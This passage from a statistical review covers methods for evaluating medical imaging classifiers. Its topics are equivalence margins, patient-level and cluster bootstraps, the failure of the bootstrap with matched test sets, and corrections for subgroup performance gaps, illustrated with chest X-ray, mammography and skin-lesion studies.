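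| MedGemma-1.5-4B minus text-only model | 4.6 | 2.0 to 7.4 | 2.3 to 6.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Text-only model minus radiologists | 7.5 | −5.9 to 21.1 | −3.6 to 18.8 | No | Not shown |

Qwen3-VL and MedGemma are each significantly better than the text-only model but also equivalent to it within a 10-point margin, because the data show that each difference is above zero and below 10 points. In the last row, the data don't show that the difference is above zero or that it is below 10 points. That comparison used only 80 cases, all of which had the finding, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

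A 10-point margin for calling two models equivalent is generous here. The text-only model had a balanced accuracy of 53.0%, where guessing gives 50%, and Qwen3-VL had 61.0%. With this margin, a model that uses the X-ray can count as equivalent to one that never receives it.

The chest X-ray study reported no equivalence tests, but its published intervals allow rough ones for the six findings without a significant gap between risk groups. For pneumonia, the low-risk AUROC was 0.015 higher, with a 90% interval of about −0.02 to 0.05. If the team had set a margin of 0.06 in advance, the two groups would have counted as equivalent. For fracture, the low-risk AUROC was 0.032 lower, with an interval of about −0.11 to 0.05. That margin would not have shown equivalence, because the AUROC could still be about 0.11 lower in low-risk patients.

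## What to resample: images, patients or matched pairs

The bootstrap that Wang and colleagues describe draws chest X-rays one at a time, as if each came from a different person. But two X-rays of the same patient show the same heart and scars, and often the same disease, so the second adds less information than an X-ray of someone new. A confidence interval that ignores this is usually too narrow, and more resamples don't widen it. Matching complicates the choice further, because the negative paired with each positive depends on what else is in the test set.

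### The cost of ignoring repeated images

The design effect measures how much repeated images inflate the variance of an average. If every patient has *m* images and the scores of two images of the same patient have a correlation of ρ, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

The variance of a sum of *m* scores contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times a variance. Dividing by the variance of a sum of *m* independent scores gives the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The interval has to be wider by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

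Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, studied a blood test for a pig virus, with up to six samples from each pig. Differences between pigs accounted for 0.238 of a total variance of 0.532 among samples with the same infection status, so ρ is 0.45. If each pig gives six samples, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.45, or about 3.2. So 600 samples from 100 pigs give only as much information as about 185 independent samples, and the correct interval is 1.8 times as wide as one that treats the samples as independent. The narrower interval, nominally 95%, would extend only 1.09 true standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, and would contain the true value about 72% of the time.

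The formula is for averages, and an AUROC is only approximately an average of independent contributions. Pang and colleagues' simulations show how well the formula works for AUROCs. They generated 2,000 simulated data sets for each setting, each with six samples from each of 100 pigs. They then compared a bootstrap that draws single samples with a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole pigs and keeps all their samples. The table shows the settings in which a pig's status never changed. In each pair of coverage figures, the first is for a true AUROC of 0.91 and the second is for 0.75.

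| Correlation within a pig | Design effect | Coverage predicted from the formula, single samples | Simulated coverage, single samples | Simulated coverage, whole pigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.1 | 94% | 93.6%, 94.3% | 94.2%, 94.7% |
| 0.45 | 3.2 | 72% | 75.1%, 74.3% | 93.7%, 94.6% |
| 0.98 | 5.9 | 58% | 55.2%, 57.1% | 94.3%, 94.2% |

The cluster bootstrap's coverage was slightly below 95% throughout. When the correlation was negligible, its intervals were only 1% to 3% wider.

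Pang and colleagues also tried a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws pigs and then redraws the samples within each one. This counts some of the variation within pigs twice. When the correlation was near zero, the intervals were about a third wider than the cluster bootstrap's and had 99% coverage.

Resampling single samples reduces coverage less when the same subject supplies both positives and negatives. In a second set of simulations, the first sample from each infected pig was taken before infection. With a correlation of 0.45, resampling single samples gave coverage of 81% to 82%, compared with 74% to 75% in the first set. If a pig has unusually high readings, the higher scores of its positive samples raise the AUROC and the higher score of its negative sample lowers it, so the effects partly cancel. On the real data, where many pigs had samples of both kinds, resampling whole pigs gave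 a slightly narrower interval than resampling single samples (0.041 against 0.042).

### Obuchowski's formula

Nancy Obuchowski extended DeLong's method to repeated measurements in 1997, in *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered ROC Curve Data*. Obuchowski's version starts from the same share of correct comparisons for each image, but adds up each patient's deviations from the AUROC before squaring them. Apart from small-sample corrections, the result is

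$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \sum_{i}\left(\frac{a_i}{P} + \frac{b_i}{N}\right)^2$$

where *P* and *N* are the numbers of positive and negative images, *a* is the sum of the deviations of patient *i*'s positives, and *b* is the same sum for the patient's negatives.

Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 and a patient has three positive images that each outscore 95% of the negatives, so each deviates from the AUROC by +0.15. Squaring the deviations separately, as DeLong's method does, gives 3 × 0.15² = 0.07, but squaring their sum gives 0.45² = 0.20. If the patient also has a negative image that only 60% of the positives outscore, its deviation is −0.20. With equal numbers of positives and negatives in the dataset, the squared sum falls to (0.45 − 0.20)² = 0.06, which is less than the 0.11 from squaring all four deviations separately.

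The formula needs no random draws, so it is a quick way to check a cluster bootstrap. Like DeLong's method, it relies on a normal approximation, whose accuracy depends on the number of patients, not the number of images.

### Two imaging studies that resample patients

*Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (Antonijevic and Vidakovic, July 2026) resampled patients 2,000 times, keeping every image of each patient drawn. The dataset had 1,880 breast images from 308 patients, with a median of eight images per patient.

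The AUROC for telling malignant images from normal ones was 0.806 (interval 0.772 to 0.838). The published interval is 0.066 wide, whereas Hanley and McNeil's formula, which assumes independent images, gives a width of 0.048 for 636 malignant and 620 normal images. Squaring the ratio of the widths gives a design effect of about 1.9. This is well below what eight images per patient could produce, partly because many patients had disease in one breast and a normal image of the other.

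They also averaged each patient's scores and computed an AUROC over patients, which was 0.834 (0.781 to 0.883). Using one score per patient removes the clustering, but the AUROC then measures how well the classifier picks out patients with cancer somewhere, rather than images that show it.

Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, tested chest X-ray classifiers on 1,349 examinations from 1,136 patients. If no patient had more than two examinations, the design effect could not exceed 1.32, even if results from the same patient were perfectly correlated. The correct interval would then be at most 15% wider than one from resampling examinations individually. Resampling patients would make little difference here, but it takes no extra effort.

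Both studies used the same patients for the two AUROCs in each comparison. Shahid and Iqbal's two main models had average AUROCs of 0.783 and 0.780, each with an interval about 0.062 wide. Separate bootstrap draws for each model would have given an interval about 0.088 wide for the difference. Using the same draws for both models gave an interval from −0.004 to 0.010, about one-sixth as wide.

### Patients who move between risk groups

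Wang and colleagues split their data by patient, but for the bootstrap they describe only drawing by label and don't mention patients.

MIMIC-CXR has nearly six images per patient on average. For consolidation, even slight clustering could change the conclusion. The gap between the lowest-risk and highest-risk quarters is 0.076, with a corrected interval of about 0.007 to 0.145, and widening that interval by a little over 10% would make it include zero. If patients contributed six images each to a risk group, a within-patient correlation of a little over 0.04 would widen it that much. The true correlation is probably much higher, but patients with both positive and negative images would offset some of its effect. A new analysis by patient is needed to settle whether the gap is significant.

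The hip fracture result is much less sensitive to correlation between images from the same patient. The fully matched set has 2.2 images per patient, so a correlation of 0.5 would give a design effect of 1.6. The interval around the AUROC of 0.52 would then be 0.44 to 0.60 instead of 0.46 to 0.58.

The risk groups raise another problem, because prior risk is estimated for each examination, so one patient's examinations can fall into different groups. Suppose a patient's only earlier admission was for a broken wrist. At the next admission, the estimated risk of edema is low, but doctors discover heart failure. The earlier notes for any later X-ray then include the summary of that stay, and the X-ray may fall in the highest-risk quarter.

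Drawing patients separately within each risk group would treat a patient with images in both groups as two unrelated people. The program should draw patients from the whole test set and then sort their images into the risk groups. The number of positives in each group will vary from draw to draw, as it would with new patients. For a rare finding, some draws may contain no positives. Shahid and Iqbal discarded any draw in which a finding had only positives or only negatives, which is harmless if such draws are rare.

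### Why repeating the matching can fail

Resampling from a finished matched set while keeping the pairs fixed leaves out two kinds of uncertainty. A different sample of patients would have included different negatives, so the matching would have picked different partners. A text classifier trained on other notes would also have given different prior risks.

Abadie and Imbens proved in *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators* (2006; journal version 2008) that resampling from the full test set and repeating the matching each time can give the wrong answer, even in a very simple case.

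Their case is a treatment study. Each treated person is matched to the untreated person, or control, with the closest value of a single variable, and the estimated effect is the average difference in outcome within pairs. Matching is with replacement, so several treated people can share a control. The estimate itself behaves well, with no bias and a normal distribution in large samples, but the bootstrap gets its variance wrong:

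| Controls | Treated | Bootstrap variance divided by true variance, large samples | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.62 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.19 | 97.2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.88 | 93.4% |

The ratio can range from 0.83 to 1.74, depending on the number of treated people per control. Abadie and Imbens stress that a larger sample doesn't remove the error. Using 1,000 resamples instead of 100 changed the coverage by only 0.3 percentage points in the case they checked.

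Duplicates cause the problem. A resample has as many controls as the original, but some appear more than once, so about 37% of the original controls are missing. The effect is easiest to follow when controls are plentiful and each is matched to at most one treated person. In their example, treated people all have the same outcome, so only the controls' outcomes add uncertainty. Each matched control should contribute a variance of 1.

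- If a treated person's control is in the resample (63% of cases), every copy of that person is matched to it. The number of copies is 1 on average, with a variance of 1. The control's weight therefore changes from 1 to the number of copies, and the expected squared change is 1, which is correct.
- If the control is missing (37% of cases), its weight drops from 1 to 0, a squared change of 1. All copies of the treated person move together to another control, which adds an expected squared change of 2. The total is 3.

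The average is 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 3, or 1.74. When controls are scarce, each is matched to many treated people. A control with many matches tends to keep many in the resamples, so the estimate varies too little.

Lin and Han (2024), in *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators*, proved that the same bootstrap becomes valid if the number of controls per treated person grows with the sample size, but more slowly. Averaging over many controls reduces the effect of losing any one. With more than one matching variable, their result also requires a correction for the remaining differences between matched people. The result doesn't cover a test set with one negative for each positive, however large the set is.

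### Matching each image only once

Abadie and Imbens's proof that the bootstrap fails doesn't cover the chest X-ray and hip fracture studies, which used each negative at most once. Two copies of a positive can't both be matched to the same copy of a negative, so copies of a positive no longer all get the same match. But a resample still lacks 37% of the original negatives, and the bootstrap hasn't been proved to work in this case either.

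Austin and Small (2014), in *The Use of Bootstrapping when Using Propensity-Score Matching without Replacement*, tested this case in simulations. They matched treated people to controls on the propensity score, which is the estimated probability of receiving the treatment and plays the same role as the prior risk of disease. Each of their 1,000 artificial data sets per setting had 5,000 people, 5% to 25% of them treated. A simple bootstrap drew finished pairs, and a complex one drew people, estimated the score again and repeated the matching. The table shows the average estimated standard error divided by the true one:

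| Treatment effect on | Ignoring the pairs | Drawing pairs | Repeating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A continuous outcome | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| A yes-or-no outcome | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Survival time | 1.30 | 1.09 | 1.10 |

Repeating the whole procedure in each resample (the complex bootstrap) did much less harm here than in the worst cases of Abadie and Imbens, but the simpler bootstrap was still better. Percentile intervals, the standard choice for AUROC, also performed poorly with the complex bootstrap.

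When Austin and Small then used the true propensity score instead of an estimated one, the two bootstraps gave almost the same standard errors, which were closer to the truth in most settings. This version is more like the chest X-ray study, because Wang and colleagues trained their text classifiers on other patients, so resampling the test set doesn't change the risk estimates. But coverage was still unsatisfactory when 20% or 25% of people were treated and the matching had no distance limit. Pleural effusion, support devices and lung opacity are each present in 22% to 23% of images, which is within that range, and Wang and colleagues report no distance limit.

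None of this work is about AUROC, so it doesn't prove that either bootstrap is valid for the pooled version. The pooled AUROC is less sensitive to the details of the matching than a treatment effect, which is an average of differences within pairs. Because the pooled AUROC compares every positive with every negative, it changes only when the matching selects different negatives, not when the same negatives swap partners.

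The simulations also didn't include a difficulty that arises with medical images. If most matched negatives are X-rays of the positive patients themselves, as seems likely in the chest X-ray study, resampling single images would often draw a positive without the other X-rays from the same stay. The matching would then have to use another patient's X-ray, which would tend to make the resampled AUROCs higher than the original. Resampling whole patients avoids this because it keeps each patient's images together.

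### Alternatives and their conditions

If no patient appears in more than one pair, an evaluator can resample the existing matched pairs and compute the pooled AUROC from them. *Robust Post-Matching Inference* (Abadie and Spiess, 2022) shows that, in regressions on matched data, ordinary standard errors that ignore the matching are valid in large samples if matching is without replacement and the regression model is correct, but can fail if the model is wrong. A 2016 talk by Spiess with the same title gave two remedies for matching without replacement: standard errors clustered by match, and a bootstrap that draws whole matches. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (2019) also recommends clustering by pair in paired experiments, because clustering by individual can produce too many false positives in regressions that include a term for each pair.

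For AUROC, keeping pairs together usually narrows the interval. A high-risk positive and its matched negative both tend to have high scores, which raises the positive's share of correct comparisons and lowers the negative's. The two shares are therefore negatively correlated, and their effects on AUROC partly cancel when a resample repeats the pair. If the shares have equal variance and their correlation is −*r*, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With a correlation of −0.26, the interval would be 14% narrower.

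The condition about patients is hard to meet in imaging. One patient's positive image may be matched to a second patient's negative image, while the second patient's positive image is matched to an image from a third patient. Such chains can link most of the test set, leaving no separate blocks to resample.

Another option is to draw patients and keep the original matching fixed. Glazer and Pimentel (2022), in *Robust inference for matching under rolling enrollment*, did this for a similar problem with baseball players. They matched injured players to uninjured ones, who could each serve as a control at several points in the season. Their bootstrap draws whole players and gives each observation the weight it had in the original matching. This avoids the clumping of duplicates, and they proved that it works in large samples even when the matching reuses controls.

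The proof requires a regression adjustment that first subtracts the outcome expected from the matching variables. In simulations with 400 treated people and 600 controls, coverage was 94.8% when the regression had the right form and errors were independent, and 94.5% when errors were correlated within people. When errors were correlated and the regression had the wrong form, coverage fell to 89.8%, compared with 86.0% for standard errors clustered by person.

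The pooled AUROC has no such adjustment. If the program resamples patients without matching them again, the positives and negatives no longer have exactly the same distribution of risk. This adds variation, so the interval is likely to be somewhat too wide. The covariate-adjusted AUROC should be less affected, because it compares only cases with similar risk.

Abadie and Imbens recommend either their own variance formula, which is for treatment effects, or subsampling. Subsampling repeatedly draws a smaller number of patients without replacement, so no patient appears twice in a subsample, and redoes the matching each time. The standard deviation across subsamples then has to be scaled down to give the standard error for the full test set. If the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.05 across subsamples of 200 patients from a test set of 2,000, the standard error is about 0.05 × √(200/2,000),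 or 0.016.

This works for a wide range of statistics if the subsample is large but still a small fraction of the data. It is hard to meet both conditions when a finding is rare. "Pleural other" has about 230 positives in the chest X-ray test set, so a subsample of a tenth of the patients would contain about 23. It would also have fewer negatives to choose from, so the matches would be worse than in the full set.

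To include the uncertainty in the prior risk, the program would have to draw new training patients as well, refit the text classifier, and match again. Besides the problems with duplicates, this takes a lot of computation. For pleural effusion alone, matching about 4,800 positives with 16,000 negatives requires computing 76 million distances per resample. A faster check is to match again with a second risk estimate, such as the one Wang and colleagues made from word counts, and see how much the AUROC changes.

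### A procedure for a matched test set

The following steps combine these results to compare the standard and matched AUROC. Some of the evidence comes from treatment effects, and applying it to AUROC is a reasonable guess.

1. **Decide what is fixed.** If the question is how this classifier performs after matching on this risk estimate, neither needs refitting. If the question is about prior risk in general, the interval also has to reflect the uncertainty in the text classifier. This is a choice of question, so it needs no proof.
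2. **Match once.** Use each negative at most once, set a distance limit, and exclude negatives from the positive's own patient unless the aim is to detect changes within a patient. Report how many positives and how many different patients remain. Simulations of treatment effects support the distance limit. The rule about patients has neither proof nor simulations behind it.
3. **Draw patients from the full test set.** Draw with replacement, as many patients as there are, and keep all their images. Simulations support this for a single AUROC, but Pang and colleagues left differences between AUROCs for later work.
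4. **Compute both AUROCs from each draw.** Use all the drawn images for the standard AUROC, and only those from the original matched set for the matched one. An image counts as often as its patient was drawn. Subtract, and read the interval off the percentiles. Holding the matching fixed has both a proof and simulations for regression-adjusted treatment effects, but neither for AUROC.
5. **Draw pairs as a check on the matched AUROC, if no patient is in more than one pair.** There is a proof for linear regression and there are simulations for treatment effects, but neither for AUROC.
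6. **Repeat the matching within each draw from step 3.** Copies of a patient must keep the original patient number, or a positive could be matched to a negative from its own copy. Use 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences instead of percentiles. Simulations of treatment effects support this for matching without replacement. With replacement and a fixed number of matches, there is a proof that it fails, and subsampling should take its place.
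7. **Report the wider interval if steps 4 and 6 disagree.** This is a cautious convention with no proof or simulations behind it.
8. **Measure the coverage.** Treat the patients in a large test set as the whole population, draw many artificial test sets of a few hundred patients, and run steps 2 to 4 on each. Then count how often the interval contains the difference found in the full set. This would supply the missing simulations for AUROC, though low coverage could also come from poorer matches in the smaller sets, so the evaluator should record the matching distances too.

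## Many subgroups at once: when the largest gap is noise

Researchers who compare more than two groups often report the gap between the best and worst group results. This gap is positive even if a classifier works equally well for every group, because sampling error raises some groups' results and lowers others'.

### Five groups with no real difference

Suppose a classifier has a true AUROC of 0.85 in five equally large groups, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best-minus-worst gap averages 2.33 standard errors, or 0.047. Splitting the same patients into more groups increases the gap, because there are more results to pick the extremes from and each one is less precise:

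| Number of groups | Standard error in each group | Average gap from chance alone | Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| 15 | 0.035 | 0.120 | 0.166 |

A study of the five groups might find AUROCs of 0.82, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.88, a gap of 0.06 between the highest and lowest. If the true AUROC were the same in all five groups, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 21% of the time.

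A percentile bootstrap makes the problem worse because it treats the five observed AUROCs as the truth and adds new sampling error to them. The gap therefore averages about 0.071 across resamples, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.12. Like the intervals for Kunwor and colleagues' skin-tone gaps, this interval excludes zero because a best-minus-worst gap can't be negative. The interval for a difference between two groups named in advance can include zero, since that difference can be negative.

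### Subtracting the sampling error

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summaries of group differences, including the best-minus-worst gap, and found that all six overstate the true differences. They recommend using the variance between groups, because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the observed variance is too large by the average squared standard error, so they subtract it:

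$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{observed variance} - \text{average of SE}^2$$

In the example, subtracting the squared standard error (0.0004) from the observed variance (0.0005) leaves 0.0001, so the estimated standard deviation between groups falls from 0.022 to 0.010. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Lum and colleagues replace it with zero.

A bootstrap adds the sampling error a second time, so the correction has to be about twice as large. The variance in the example's resamples averages 0.0009, and subtracting 0.0008 gives 0.0001 again. Lum and colleagues tested this "double-corrected" estimate on simulated data with 100 groups of 50 people, using accuracy as the measure. The table shows how often the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance:

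| True accuracy | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

They also applied it to a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the model's sensitivity appeared to differ significantly between race groups and between age groups, but with it, both intervals included zero. The smallest age group had about 15 people, or 0.1% of the test set.

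The corrected variance doesn't show which group the model performs badly on. Lum and colleagues derived the double correction for proportions, such as accuracy and sensitivity, so anyone using it for AUROC would have to adapt and test it.

### Permutation tests and the meval toolbox

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents a software toolbox for medical imaging that tests each group separately with a permutation test. The test shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one.

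Plain shuffling can give too many false alarms if a disease is more common in one group. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated two groups of 200 people, with 80% positive in one and 20% in the other. The classifier had a sensitivity of 90% in both. The groups had about 160 and 40 positives, so the difference in sensitivity had a standard error of 0.053. Shuffling gives each group about 100 positives and reduces the standard error to 0.042, so the shuffled differences vary too little. A test at the 5% level gave a false alarm 12.2% of the time.

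Dividing every difference, real or shuffled, by its own standard error reduced the false alarm rate to 4.9%, compared with 10.8% for a basic bootstrap. The toolbox divides by the standard error.

The toolbox also limits the number of tests by comparing each group with only one opposite group, and then applies the Holm correction. Five race groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combined groups, and comparing every pair would take 780 tests. The opposite group differs on every attribute, so women under 25 are compared with men aged 25 or over. Younger men and older women are in neither group, and a significant difference could come from sex, age or both.

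Sutariya and Petersen tried the toolbox on 1,757 images from MIMIC-CXR. The specificity for "no finding", which is one minus the underdiagnosis rate, differed significantly between race groups, but the AUROC did not.

### Race and sex in 133 classifiers

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern holds more widely. They used 702,206 images from 10 public collections of chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. Their 133 classifiers, 117 of them for chest X-rays, combined 13 public image networks with logistic regressions. Each classifier had one threshold for all patients, set to find 80% of the positives in a validation set.

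For each classifier, they measured the best-minus-worst gap and compared it with the gaps that chance would produce:

1. Draw patients with replacement, keeping all of each patient's images.
2. Compute each group's result in the resample and subtract the same group's result in the full test set. This removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only sampling error.
3. Take the largest remainder minus the smallest.
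4. Repeat 1,000 times. The average is the gap expected by chance, and the p-value is the share of these gaps at least as large as the observed one.

In the five-group example, the values from step 3 would average 0.047 and the p-value would be about 0.21. Lotfinia and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5%.

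The table shows the median gaps between race groups for the 117 chest X-ray classifiers. The false-positive rate is the share the classifier flags among images without the finding.

| | All patients | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC gap | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Classifiers with a significant AUROC gap | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| False-positive rate gap | 0.210 | 0.118 | 0.059 |
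| False-positive rate gap expected by chance | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Classifiers with a significant false-positive rate gap | 117 | 107 | 54 |

Combining all patients makes hospital a confounder. For example, all the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR, and 77% of the Asian patients came from CheXpert. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each hospital separately.

This may not be the only reason the significant AUROC gaps disappeared. In MIMIC-CXR, the median gap was as large as it was for all patients, but the gap expected by chance was larger because there were fewer patients. A gap there typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant even before the correction for multiple tests, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of 0.05. In CheXpert, the median gap was almost exactly what chance would produce.

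The test can detect large enough AUROC gaps. It found significant gaps between age groups within hospitals for 64 of the 117 classifiers. AUROC differed significantly between the sexes in only one of five chest X-ray collections, the Spanish PadChest, for 8 of 54 classifiers. Seven of the eight detect an enlarged heart, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women.

The differences in false-positive rate look like a shift in scores. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the classifiers flagged a median of 13% of Hispanic patients' images without the finding and 50% of those with it, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for edema, these rates correspond to nearly equal AUROCs, 0.79 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for White patients. The shared threshold is therefore stricter for Hispanic patients, as the global threshold was for low-risk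 patients.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining a model, but they didn't test whether separate thresholds would help. Changing the network's training had little effect on the gap in false-positive rate. Within hospitals, the median gap was 0.092 for the public networks, 0.096 for networks trained on equal numbers of images from each race group, and 0.093 for a network with random, untrained weights. This suggests the gap doesn't come from what the networks learned in pretraining. It could still come from the logistic regressions, the labels or the patients.

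### Counting images instead of patients

Lotfinia and colleagues also repeated the test as if every image came from a different patient. To measure each version's false alarm rate, they shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A valid test at the 5% level should then give a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Measure | False alarms, resampling patients | False alarms, counting images |
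|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| False-positive rate | 5.2% | 52.0% |

Resampling patients made the gap expected by chance 2.10 times as large for the false-positive rate, but only 1.18 times as large for AUROC. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 4.4 and 1.4. AUROC is probably less affected because, as with the pigs, a patient's positive and negative images partly offset each other.

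The team also tested gaps from published studies, using the reported group sizes. For the skin lesion classifiers of Daneshjou and colleagues, none of the six AUROC gaps between light and dark skin was significant after correction, not even the HAM 10000 gap of 0.15, which looks significant on its own.

### Groups found by an algorithm

Bissoto and colleagues (2025) used a simplified version of the DOMINO method to find the weak chest X-ray groups mentioned at the start. A general-purpose image network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorts the images into 15 groups using these numbers and the classifier's predictions. The team increased the weight given to the predictions until just before the groups became much more mixed in their recorded attributes.

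The method found a group of skin lesion images, 721 benign and 17 malignant, on which the classifier's accuracy was 5%. The classifier therefore got about 37 of the 738 images right, so it must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant.

Sampling error can't explain such a low accuracy, but the way the method forms groups might. If it puts flagged images together, the group's accuracy is the share of flagged images that are malignant. When a disease is rare, that share can be very low even for a useful classifier.

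Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) examined the chest X-ray groups in more detail in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. The classifier detects enlarged hearts in images from CheXpertPlus, a version of CheXpert with more patient information. The 22,281 test images fell into 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images.

| Measure | Range across recorded groups | Range across discovered groups | Discovered groups with a significant difference |
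|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 | 11 of 15 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 | 7 of 15 |
| AUROC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 | 1 of 15 |

A5, the only group with a significant AUROC gap, had an AUROC of 0.67, a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. Its images all received high scores from the classifier. The team controlled for all the recorded attributes and found no other explanation.

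A classifier with no weak group of patients would give almost the same result as A5. Suppose it has an AUROC of 0.86, a specificity of 94% and bell-shaped scores, on data where 15% of the images are positive, as in this study. Among the images it flags, 59% are positive, compared with 61% in A5, and the AUROC is 0.69. The AUROC falls because the flagged images exclude the easy negatives, which have low scores. A5 is therefore weak evidence of a hidden group of patients.

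The same sorting can lower the sensitivity of the other groups, because it puts many of the detected cases in A5. One group, mostly men with a high body mass index, had a sensitivity of 0.10, and a second search found a group of older patients with a sensitivity of 0.17. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients for manual review. But in the recorded data, the classifier's sensitivity was 0.47 for morbidly obese patients and 0.45 for everyone over 60, compared with 0.47 overall.

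### Checking that a discovered group is real

Bissoto and colleagues fitted their clusters on a validation set and measured performance on a separate test set. They then compared each cluster with all other images, using a Bonferroni correction, although their tests treated images as independent.

They also looked for recorded attributes that were unusually common in each group. Many groups matched a type of X-ray view or the presence of medical devices, but several had no clear explanation.

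A test with known answers used two artificial marks, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, added mostly to positive training images. The method recovered all four combinations of the marks without any information about them. This shows it can find strong, visible features, but real ones may be subtler.

Finally, they retrained the classifier to do better on a discovered group in which pacemakers were common. Balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement amounts to about six images if half of the 200 were positive, and they report no interval for it.

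### Why the weakest group needs fresh data

In the earlier example with 15 equal groups, the lowest AUROC averages 1.74 standard errors below the true value, or about 0.79 instead of 0.85. In new patients, the same group would average 0.85. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for choosing the group because it had the lowest AUROC. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) quantifies this problem for clinical trials. If *m* groups are tied for the largest effect, a one-sided 95% bound for the apparent best one is correct with probability 0.95 to the power *m*. For 15 groups, that is 46%.

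The simplest remedy is to choose the group on one set of patients and measure its gap on another. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested this approach on a language model's errors. When the errors were shuffled so that no real pattern remained, a standard test with a correction for multiple comparisons still found at least one false pattern in 5% to 7% of runs. Requiring the pattern to appear in held-out examples reduced this to about 1.5%.

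The drawback is that each half contains less data. With about 75 to 80 examples in each half, their search method confirmed a real 10-percentage-point difference less than 4% of the time.

Bissoto and colleagues fitted their groups on separate images, and the Bonferroni correction accounts for testing all 15. But the lowest test result is still likely to be below that group's true performance. For a fairer estimate, they could pick the weakest group on the validation set and report its test result. Fresh data wouldn't help with A5, however, because a group defined by high scores will have a low AUROC in any sample.

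If there is too little data to split, an evaluator can use bounds that hold for every group at once. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) bootstraps the largest error across all the groups and makes every bound wide enough to cover it. The bounds remain valid for a group chosen after seeing the results, as long as that group was on a list fixed beforehand. The method works for averages over individual cases, such as sensitivity or the false-positive rate, so it doesn't directly apply to AUROC. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes a bootstrap correction for the best group in a clinical trial. That correction also requires a fixed list of candidate groups.

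### Searching for groups or choosing them in advance

Wang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing in advance to compare the lowest and highest quarters of prior risk. The difference could therefore be negative, as it was for fractures. Choosing the groups in advance also makes a test more sensitive. In the five-group example, a difference between two such groups has to exceed 0.055 to be significant, while the gap between the best and worst groups has to exceed 0.077.

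Doctors can also act on a group defined by prior risk, because they can estimate the risk before the scan. To use a group like A5, they would first have to run the classifier and the clustering program.

However, researchers who choose the groups in advance can miss the one that matters. The public X-ray collection had no record of chest drains, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered that weakness only by studying the classifier's mistakes. They measured the gap on the same test images, so it may be overstated. But because they defined the groups by whether a drain was visible, not by the classifier's scores, other researchers could look for the same weakness in new images.
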